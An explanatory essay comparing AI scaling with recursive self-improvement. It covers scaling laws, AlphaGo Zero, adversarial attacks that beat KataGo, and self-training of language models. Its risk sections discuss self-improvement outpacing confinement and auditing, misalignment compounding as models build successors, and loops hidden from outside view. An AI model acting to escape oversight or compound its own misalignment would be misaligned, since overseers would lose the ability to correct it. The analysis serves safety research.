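# Self-Improving AI Compared with Scaling: Safety and Sudden Capability Gains

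## What scaling and self-improvement are, and what would make one riskier

AI systems become more capable in two main ways. One is scaling, in which a company trains a model with more computing power, more data or more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The other is a self-improvement loop, in which an AI system's output helps improve that system or its successor, and the improved system's output then helps with the next improvement.

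Self-improvement has a more alarming reputation than scaling. Writers on AI have linked it to runaway growth since the 1960s, while scaling follows one of the better-measured curves in the field. Whether it deserves this reputation depends largely on what the self-improvement loop changes and what checks the result.

### Scaling

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Researchers call its average error on unseen text the loss. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at roughly six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

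Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss falls as a power law in compute:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute, spent on a model of the best size for that budget, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The exponent is so small that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by only about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

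The curve must eventually flatten, as Kaplan and colleagues said, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) lists several later studies that add a constant to the formula to improve its fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats that constant as a floor under the loss and warns that the slope differs between experimental regimes. In that version, the 11% applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, and the law is a local empirical rule not derived from a theorem.

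Still, the power law lets a company estimate a model's loss before paying to train it. The model's abilities are harder to estimate, because the loss averages over every token and a small drop can hide a new skill. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, an older essay, interprets the power law as strongly diminishing returns and concludes that scaling alone is unlikely to produce a rapid takeoff. It leaves open the possibility that scale could push a model past a threshold at which self-improvement starts to work.

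Capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a given level of capability requires. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a 700-fold rise in effective compute lowers the loss by about 28%, and better algorithms can produce that rise without any extra chips. AI systems now help to look for such improvements.

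### Three kinds of loop

Researchers use the vocabulary of self-improvement loosely. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and complained that terms like "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" lump together very different ambitions. They propose asking what the system changes, and three answers matter most here.

A loop can change the model's **training data**. The model writes a batch of answers, a check removes the bad ones, and the developer trains the model on the rest. The improved model then writes the next batch. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require that this cycle run without continuing human annotation and that each round build on the last, but they allow outside checkers. The gains are stored in the model's weights (its parameters), which people cannot read as they would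 read a program.

A loop can instead keep the weights fixed and change the agent's **scaffold**, the program that turns the model into an agent by supplying its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. The agent edits its own instructions or code, runs tests and keeps the edits that help. Chen and colleagues point out that both people and the agent can inspect and edit a scaffold from outside.

The widest loop changes the **research** that builds the next model. AI systems write the training code, run experiments and help decide which changes go into a successor. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged. People still chose the problems. A research loop can contain the other two, since its experiments may involve new training data or scaffolds.

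Any of these loops may also change how its own results are evaluated. Chen and colleagues found few systems that rewrite their definition of "better" without human review, and they consider the safety stakes highest in those systems.

Scaling and self-improvement overlap more than the phrase "scaling versus self-improvement" suggests. Developers already train large models partly on text that earlier models wrote, filtered or graded. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, they can do this at scale without the model degrading if they filter hard and mix in human data. Such work also reduces the compute that scaling requires. Yang and colleagues describe DCLM, a project that used models to filter web text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the result reached 64% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 40% less compute than the previous best. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed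 up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic rightly warns against reading this as a speedup of real training runs, since the figure depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Still, the task creates a feedback loop in which models directly reduce the compute needed for scaling, and larger models in turn write better data and code.

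### From Good to the present definitions

The idea is much older than any system that could carry it out. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it through a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing and a 1959 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. The classic statement is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagines a machine that outdoes every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good concluded that this machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations drop that condition, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) keeps it.

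The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) came later. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits it to a 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In a post of 1 December 2008, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky claimed that a process able to improve other processes should either flatline or explode once someone applies it to itself, and that anything like the steady pace of human progress was very unlikely. A follow-up, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, expressed this as a formula. Ordinary progress is a function of time, y = F(t), but with recursion the *rate* of progress depends on the level already reached, dy/dt = F(y). Recursion alone does not guarantee continued improvement. A compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) can optimise its own code, but the gain is bounded and the process stops.

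Readers objected in the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog that published the argument. One wrote that research in a fixed field yields only logarithmic returns, so steady output needs exponentially growing effort. Yudkowsky asked what else, besides diminishing returns, could plausibly slow the AI down, and why the AI would not simply remove that obstacle. The commenters had a point, at least about the mathematics. If dy/dt = 1/y, then y grows like the square root of time, so its growth keeps slowing but it neither flatlines nor explodes.

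Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recast the intelligence explosion as a quantitative question, using the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Let k be the number of further neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is slightly above one, the reaction grows at a pace people can follow, and if it is far above one, the reaction explodes. The equivalent of k for AI research is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues make the point against Good in economic terms, arguing that the explosion may never happen if ideas get harder to find or some input runs short.

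Current definitions of RSI disagree about how strong the feedback must be. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted them in a 2026 note:

- *Any feedback* from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. METR puts the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk here. Forethought is at least as inclusive, and applies the term even where people still do almost all of the work.
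- *Full automation*, where an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Favaro and Clark use the term this way.
- *Faster-than-exponential growth*. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, requires a closed loop whose gains get bigger each time round without losses to friction, and expects friction to win.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) by whether a system revises the mechanism that governs its own later updates. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records Clark's distinction between "maximalist" RSI, in which a system designs its successor unaided, and "prosaic" RSI, in which AI companies' productivity compounds.

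Whether Anthropic has achieved RSI depends on which of these definitions is used. It clearly has if any feedback counts, but in June 2026 it said it had not yet done so by its own definition. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term for technical purposes and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution while human labour and compute stay fixed. A process should be called "recursive" only if each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one. Feedback alone is too common to qualify, since computers have helped to design computers for decades.

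### Capability jumps

A capability jump is a gain that arrives much faster than expected from the earlier trend. The natural way to measure it is by how many months of progress at the earlier rate happen in one month.

Suppose a company's models gain one point a month on some index for two years. A new model then arrives two months after the last one and scores eight points higher. That gain would have taken eight months at the old pace, so progress was four times as fast. If the company had waited eight months between releases, the same gain would have matched the old trend.

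The rate of progress after the jump matters as much as the jump itself. It may fall back to one point a month, in which case the gain was a one-off. It may settle at four points a month, or keep climbing to six and then nine. Nobody can tell from a single release which of these will happen.

Measuring progress in months also avoids mistaking steady doubling for acceleration. Anthropic cites measurements of the length of software tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours two years later. Any steady doubling looks explosive when plotted in hours. The acceleration shows up in the doubling time, which fell from about seven months to about four, so each month brought 7/4, or 1.75, months of progress at the earlier rate. That is a substantial acceleration, but much less dramatic than the raw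 hours suggest.

A jump in scores can also reflect amplification, where training makes a model reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Compounding gives the model new abilities or makes its gains accelerate. One way to look for the difference is to measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

### Accuracy, cost and delay

Every self-improvement loop needs a verifier to decide whether an output is right, such as the rules of a game, a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. Chen and colleagues call the verifier the one bottleneck that recurs everywhere, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the verifier is stronger. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of the self-improvement systems it surveyed work toward targets that a machine can check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the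 Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, concludes that progress on such tasks, including coding, need not carry over to the other abilities that self-improvement would require.

The verifier's **accuracy** matters most where the model is weakest. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model gets 100 of 1,000 hard problems right, the verifier accepts those 100 answers and 45 wrong ones, so 31% of the new training data is wrong. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 easy problems right, the verifier accepts only 5 wrong answers, well under 1% of the data. Repeating the process makes this worse, because training rewards whatever the verifier accepts. *MetaRSI / RSI2* argues that a fixed verifier sets a fixed limit on improvement, and that the model's behaviour will concentrate on the errors the verifier misses.

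The **time and money** needed to judge each attempt limit how many a loop can judge. A test suite can grade a million programs, far more than an expert who needs a day for each. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing most of the code.

**Delay** in getting results limits how many rounds fit into a year. If each round made a system 10% better, quarterly rounds would make it 46% better in a year, and weekly rounds would make it about 142 times as good. No real loop is likely to sustain that rate, but the difference explains why code improves faster under a loop than fields like medicine, where some effects on patients take decades to appear.

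Delay also gives people time to react, so shortening the wait for feedback makes a loop harder to supervise as well as more productive. In Yudkowsky's account of the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky insists that this is not an argument by analogy, and the behavior of uranium doesn't prove anything about AI.

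### What "riskier" could mean

Self-improvement could be riskier than scaling if it gives people less warning. Much safety work proceeds by trial and error, with researchers finding a failure, fixing it and looking for the next. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* argues that people get many attempts at making systems safe if self-improvement is slow, but may get only one if it is fast enough. In the fast case, methods that rely on confining or auditing a system also fail because the system becomes too capable for them. Scaling usually gives some warning, since a bigger training run needs chips and time. A self-improvement loop that finds large efficiency gains in software could give much less.

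*Does the process change what the system aims at?* The kind of loop matters more here than its speed. In a research agenda from the GPT-4 era, Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler tentatively argued that improving a model through its data is riskier than improving its algorithms, because behaviour comes mostly from data. Their thought experiment involves a model with a slight bias against some group of people that is assigned to delete "factually implausible" text from the next training set. It deletes a little too much text that is favourable to the group, so the next model is more biased and deletes more. Pu and colleagues cite experiments in which even harmless-looking further training weakened a model's safety behaviour. Favaro and Clark worry about the same mechanism in the research loop, where rare misalignment (aims or conduct that the developers did not intend) could compound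 as models build their successors, though they also think well-aligned models might find safety methods that people have missed. Scaling can carry this risk too, because large models are trained on so much model-written text.

*Can outsiders see the process and stop it?* Large training runs need large data centres, which governments can look for, though Favaro and Clark consider training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. A self-improvement loop inside a company can be even harder to see from outside, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers the most advanced work only as far as companies publish it. Outside access also has limits. Anthropic commissioned METR to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but according to Salvaggio, Anthropic redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence in the November 2026 report.

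## AlphaGo Zero: self-play judged by the rules of the game

AlphaGo Zero is a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced it in October 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes two training runs that both started from random moves and ended far above the level of the best human players.

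In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than the opponent. The rules are short, but a position can have hundreds of legal moves and a game lasts about 200 moves, so exhaustive search is infeasible. Earlier versions of AlphaGo therefore began by imitating human experts. AlphaGo Zero had only the rules, which also served as its verifier. Go is about as favourable a case for a self-improvement loop as anyone could design, because this verifier is never wrong.

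### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position s and returns p, a list of probabilities over the possible moves, and v, an estimate of who will win, from −1 (certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (certain win). The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are worthless at first.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play into the future. At every position along the way, it picks the move a with the highest score:

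Q(s,a) + w · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move. P is the network's initial probability for the move, N(s,a) is the number of times simulations have tried it, N(s) is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and w sets how much the search explores. The second part of the score is large for moves with a high P and few visits, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates highly and shifts towards those with high average values. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in the averages for the moves that led there.

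The visit counts become a new list of move probabilities, π. In the opening, a move that received 800 of the 1,600 visits gets a probability of one half. These probabilities are usually much better than the network's first guesses, because the search has checked where the guesses lead. Search greatly improves even the final network, which scored 3,055 Elo by itself and 5,185 with search. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games. The network can therefore learn from the search's stronger play, which requires only the same network and extra computing time.

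When a game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network estimated v = 0.2 for a player who went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44.

The second term penalises the network when its move probabilities differ from the search's. It multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign. If the search gives two moves 80% and 20% while the network gives them 50% each, the term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term, with c set at 0.0001, penalises large parameter values, which helps to stop the network from memorising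 particular games.

The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better games to learn from. As a safeguard, DeepMind tested the new network after every 1,000 training steps by having it play 400 games against the best one so far. The new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of the games. Between equal players, chance typically moves the result of such a match by about 2.5 percentage points, so the threshold filtered out most networks that were merely lucky.

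### How strength rose and then flattened

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The best network played them in batches of 25,000, so a new batch finished about every 22 minutes. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

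Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games. It learned faster at first and remained better at predicting human professionals' moves, but the self-taught player became stronger within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human corner sequences and later dropped some for new variants. It did not learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early, until much later in training.

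The second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days, with 29 million games. DeepMind then rated the main versions against one another, allowing five seconds a move:

| Version | Began with human games? | Hardware used to play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | Yes | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs (Google's AI chips) | 3,739 |
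| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero also won a longer match against AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

AlphaGo Zero's strength rose steeply at first and then flattened. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that an older program, Crazy Stone, rated about 1,900 on the same scale. The three-day run passed both it and AlphaGo Lee within 36 hours, a climb of more than 1,800 points. The 40-day run finished about 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee. If that run took three days to reach AlphaGo Lee's level, it then gained only about 40 points a day on average. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different networks, but the slowdown is far too large for that difference to explain.

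Each round of self-play helped the next, because a better network produced better training games. But the loop could not raise the limits set by the network's size, the search procedure and the learning rule, which stayed the same throughout a run. People chose the deeper network and retuned the search for the second run.

Human design choices also explain much of the lead over AlphaGo Lee. When Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the move and winner predictions into one network added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and hand-built features. It was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee and only 327 below AlphaGo Zero. Dropping human knowledge, though the most striking change, probably didn't add the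 most strength.

The loop also needed a lot of compute. The three-day run required roughly 1.6 trillion simulations, at about 200 moves a game. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* cites an OpenAI estimate that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, the largest AI experiment of six years earlier. Self-play turned that compute into useful training data without more human games.

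### What Go supplies and most tasks lack

AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules of Go, a scoring method, the shape of the board and its symmetries. The rules gave it an exact simulator, so it could work out what the board would look like after any sequence of moves. Its search depended on this accuracy, because a simulator's errors would build up along each line of play and the search would favour moves that work only in the simulation.

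The rules also let a computer score a finished game instantly and without error, and no amount of training could let the program change them in its own favour. The one approximation was that the program resigned games that looked hopeless, to save time. DeepMind had it play a tenth of the games to the end to check that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a winnable game.

Finally, self-play gave AlphaGo Zero **an opponent of equal strength** at every stage. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, so the results give almost no information about which moves were better. Against an equal, the beginner wins about half the games, so the results are more informative. The opponent also improves as fast as the learner, so nobody has to prepare harder exercises.

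In a comment on Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), a reader called Zvi wrote that it also helped that Go has no hidden information, no randomness and no intermediate goals. Zvi wondered whether a program trained this way could play poker without opponents learning to exploit it.

Chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) share the features that matter, and the method transferred to them easily. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a general version that learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules. It beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about a day of training. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, gjm, estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times Stockfish's processing power, and that Stockfish might have improved by a similar margin with that much extra hardware. The estimate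 involves a lot of guesswork, but it gives good reason not to credit self-play with the whole result.

Most real tasks are much less convenient than Go. A drug trial has no exact simulator, and its results can take years and still be ambiguous. A company's strategy plays out only once, against competitors whose strength nobody controls. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, since a proof checker or test suite can check an answer quickly, but neither field supplies an endless series of problems matched to the learner's level.

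### The dispute over sudden gains

AlphaGo Zero revived a 2008 argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", slang for one AI system very rapidly surpassing everything else. Hanson expected AI progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and many specialised components from many companies, so no single system would get far ahead.

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence against this. The program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and improved as a result. One laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design, and within about two years Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them. Yudkowsky argued that a better architecture alone, without self-improvement, had produced something that looked like foom, and later extended the point to scale. The speed also surprised Yudkowsky, who had lost money betting against it.

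Hanson replied that the dispute was about breadth. Computers have long had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Foom would require a single system to outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the economy. Hanson expected this to take complex combinations of many tools, so one strong program built around one simple tool was weak evidence either way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that big, lumpy innovations with large effects on a system's performance could change this view. AlphaGo Zero looks like such an innovation within Go, which leaves breadth as the main objection.

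Later language models have strengthened Yudkowsky's case about simplicity. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the same post, pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 also used a standard design and large amounts of compute to beat more specialised systems. But those models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge has held up better than one would have expected from AlphaGo Zero.

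In exchanges with Yudkowsky in 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether progress in Go had been surprising. He argued that very few people had worked on Go programs before DeepMind assigned a large team and far more compute to the problem, so fast progress was to be expected. Go programs had improved by about one "stone" a year since 1980. A stone is a unit of handicap, worth about 230 Elo points on DeepMind's conversion, which Christiano used but did not entirely trust. AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, so it was roughly on trend. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years. His prediction was only a year too early, but progress slowed after he made it, and a later forecast might have been less accurate.

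Chess supports the argument about effort. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* contrasts the gradual improvement of chess programs, which many people had worked on for decades, with AlphaGo's discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs.

But Christiano's own arithmetic shows a real jump by the time of AlphaGo Zero, which was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five years, or 3.2 months of earlier progress per month. After allowing for some extra hardware and for self-play's tendency to inflate ratings, Christiano estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of schedule. The jump looks even more sudden over the last two years, when the rating rose by 2,041 points from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, or about five months of earlier progress per month.

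Christiano attributed about three stones of AlphaGo Zero's lead over the trend to compute and most of the rest to increased effort, but he gave no formula for how much a larger team should add. Effort is a plausible explanation, but it would not have allowed anyone in 2014 to predict a jump of this size. Yudkowsky also complained that someone can always find a smooth measure in hindsight. Christiano answered that the graph of stones per year predated AlphaGo, which is a fair defense of the old trend but does not explain the break from it.

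The disagreement matters for AI research because spending in the field is now enormous. Christiano expects big jumps to be rare in fields where many people already compete, while Yudkowsky thinks a decisive system could come from a neglected area of AI research. They came closest to agreeing when Christiano accepted that progress would be extremely fast if AI systems could improve AI the way AlphaZero improved at board games. But AI research has no verifier like the rules of Go, and testing a research idea often takes expensive experiments.

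### Weaknesses that self-play missed

A Go program can be rated far above any human and still have a major weakness. Researchers found one in KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, which also learned mainly through self-play. They trained another program, known as an adversary, purely to beat it. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateur players easily beat the adversary. It wins by luring KataGo into serious blunders.

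The best-known attack exploits groups of stones that form a closed ring. KataGo does not detect the danger to its ring in time and loses the whole group. More search does not reliably prevent this. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports wins even when KataGo ran ten million simulations a move, more than 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

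KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. The Elo scale cannot represent this kind of weakness because it ranks all players in a single order from weak to strong.

As the verifier, the rules scored every training game correctly, but the program played too narrow a range of games. In self-play both sides have the same habits, so positions that neither would aim for rarely come up, and the program's mistakes in them aren't exploited. DeepMind tested each new network against the previous best, which has the same limitation because the two are likely to share blind spots. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so the evidence for these blind spots comes from similar programs. But AlphaGo Zero's training also rarely covered such positions, and its developers could not have detected the problem from a rising strength curve.

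KataGo's developers tried to defend against the attacks by adding positions from them to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well this worked. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from two newer attacks. The researchers then trained an earlier adversary further, and it learned another ring attack, with a bigger, more oblong ring. The adversary won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo running 65,536 simulations a move.

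The defence did help, since the original attack had won more often against an undefended KataGo, and the new adversary did worse as KataGo searched more. But about 18 months after the first attack became public, a superhuman program was still losing most of its games to an opponent trained to exploit it, even though the developers knew what the attack looked like and could generate and score as many practice games as their computing power allowed.

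## Language models trained on their own checked answers

A language model can improve by training on its own answers, much as a Go program improves by playing against itself, provided that a computer can check the answers. Researchers usually use mathematics problems with known solutions and programming tasks with tests, for which the check can be almost as reliable as the rules of Go. However, AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, while a language model begins with what it learned from human text. Researchers still disagree about whether this training can give a model abilities it did not start with or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

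### Keeping the right answers

*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, describes an early version of the training-data loop. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and the researchers train it on the attempts that reach the right answer. When it fails, they show it the right answer, ask for reasoning that leads to it, and train on that too. The improved model then tries again. Some later versions discard the failed attempts instead of showing the model the answers.

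Training a model on its own checked answers works only if the model already gets some answers right. GPT-2 was too weak to get started, even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses is right half the time, and the verifier checks only the final answer, so the bad reasoning behind lucky guesses also goes into the training data.

### Learning from the wrong answers too

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards also trains the model on its failed attempts, making the reasoning in them less likely and the reasoning in successful attempts more likely. It updates the model after every small batch instead of once per round.

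The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) described in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek started from a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. At each training step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. Simple rules gave points for a correct final answer and for the required format. The training method then scored each answer against the other 15 answers to the same question:

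A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the answer's reward, and A (the "advantage") sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. Without the format points, if one answer in 16 is right, it gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.26. If four are right, each of the four gets only 1.7, so a right answer has a larger effect when it is rare. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

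To keep training stable, the algorithm limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million sampled answers. On AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics contest, the model's single-attempt score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to go back and check its work. Part of the gain came in a sudden jump at step 8,200, because DeepSeek had just doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

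A single-attempt score is not enough to determine whether a rise from 15.6% to 77.9% reflects new ability or amplification of what the model could already do.

### How pass@k separates the two

Pass@k gives the model k attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of ten tasks 2% of the time. Its pass@8, the chance that it solves a task at least once in eight attempts, is 1 − 0.98^8, or 15%. Training then raises its success rate to 60% on six of the tasks and lowers it to zero on the other four. Average pass@8 rises to 60%, because the model almost always solves each of the six tasks within eight attempts and never solves the other four.

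With 64 attempts, the base model reaches 1 − 0.98^64, or 73%, while the trained model is still at 60%. The base model overtakes the trained one at 46 attempts. The trained model is far more useful to anyone who can make only a few attempts, but it can no longer solve four tasks that the base model could solve given enough attempts.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of how training on correct answers can destroy an ability. It treats a language model as a mixture of solution strategies shared across problems. Training multiplies the weight of each strategy by a factor that grows exponentially with its success. Because the weights must add up to 100%, a strategy that works on many problems gains weight at the expense of one that only a few hard problems need. Those hard problems largely determine pass@k when k is large.

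In practice, researchers draw n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked from the n would include a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, two successes in 64 attempts give a pass@8 of 24%.

### A small experiment with an exact verifier

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, used pass@k to test the basic loop in a very clean setting. The tasks resemble FlashFill, the Excel feature that works out a text edit from examples. The model sees two examples of an edit, to a name or date for example, and must write a short program that makes the same edit on other inputs.

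Tasks that ask a model to infer a program from examples are easy to make but hard to solve. A computer generates a random program and runs it on random inputs to produce the examples. An exact interpreter then runs the model's program on examples the model hasn't seen and compares the results with the correct outputs. No larger model takes part in this training loop, so the loop can't pass on a teacher's ability.

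The model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, running on a single graphics card. The starting version already had some training on these tasks. In each round, the model attempted new tasks, and Strozzi trained the next version on the programs that worked. Strozzi tested each version on 200 easy tasks, which need programs of up to three operations, and 200 hard tasks, which need up to four, one more than the training tasks.

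The gains shrank from the first round to the second. Averaged over four separate training runs, the first round raised pass@8 by 7.2 percentage points on easy tasks and the second by 1.9. On hard tasks the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. In the original run, the gain on hard tasks was slightly larger in the second round, at 3.9 points compared with 3.2, which could have been mistaken for the start of an acceleration.

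One run's scores show the crossover:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Starting model | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easy | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Hard | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The starting model outperformed the trained model at 64 attempts in all four runs, on both sets of tasks. Strozzi therefore calls the result amplification. Compounding would have required either accelerating gains or a trained model that beats what the starting model can reach with many attempts.

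The loop also had a weakness that more rounds would probably not fix. Within 64 attempts, the starting model found a program that fitted the two visible examples on 79% of the easy tasks, but it found one that also worked on the hidden examples on only 68%. On the other 11% of the easy tasks, every program that fitted the visible examples failed on the hidden ones, so the verifier had nothing to pass on to the next round.

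Anyone supervising this loop could easily have missed that the range of tasks the trained model could solve was shrinking, because the training data grew more varied, from 2.79 to 4.05 distinct correct programs per solved task.

This is careful work, but it covers one small model, one narrow kind of task and two rounds. The negative result is informative only if the design allowed compounding, as Strozzi maintains. But Strozzi later says that the setup has no mechanism to produce compounding "even in principle", because the loop trains only on successes the model can already reach. If the second claim is right, the experiment shows how this particular loop works but provides little evidence about self-training in general.

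### The same crossover in larger models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had already found the crossover with reinforcement learning. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with their trained versions on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons on programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model started behind its trained version but led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems when it had many attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

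More training made the narrowing worse. On test problems from another mathematics set, Omni-MATH, one run went as follows:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later.

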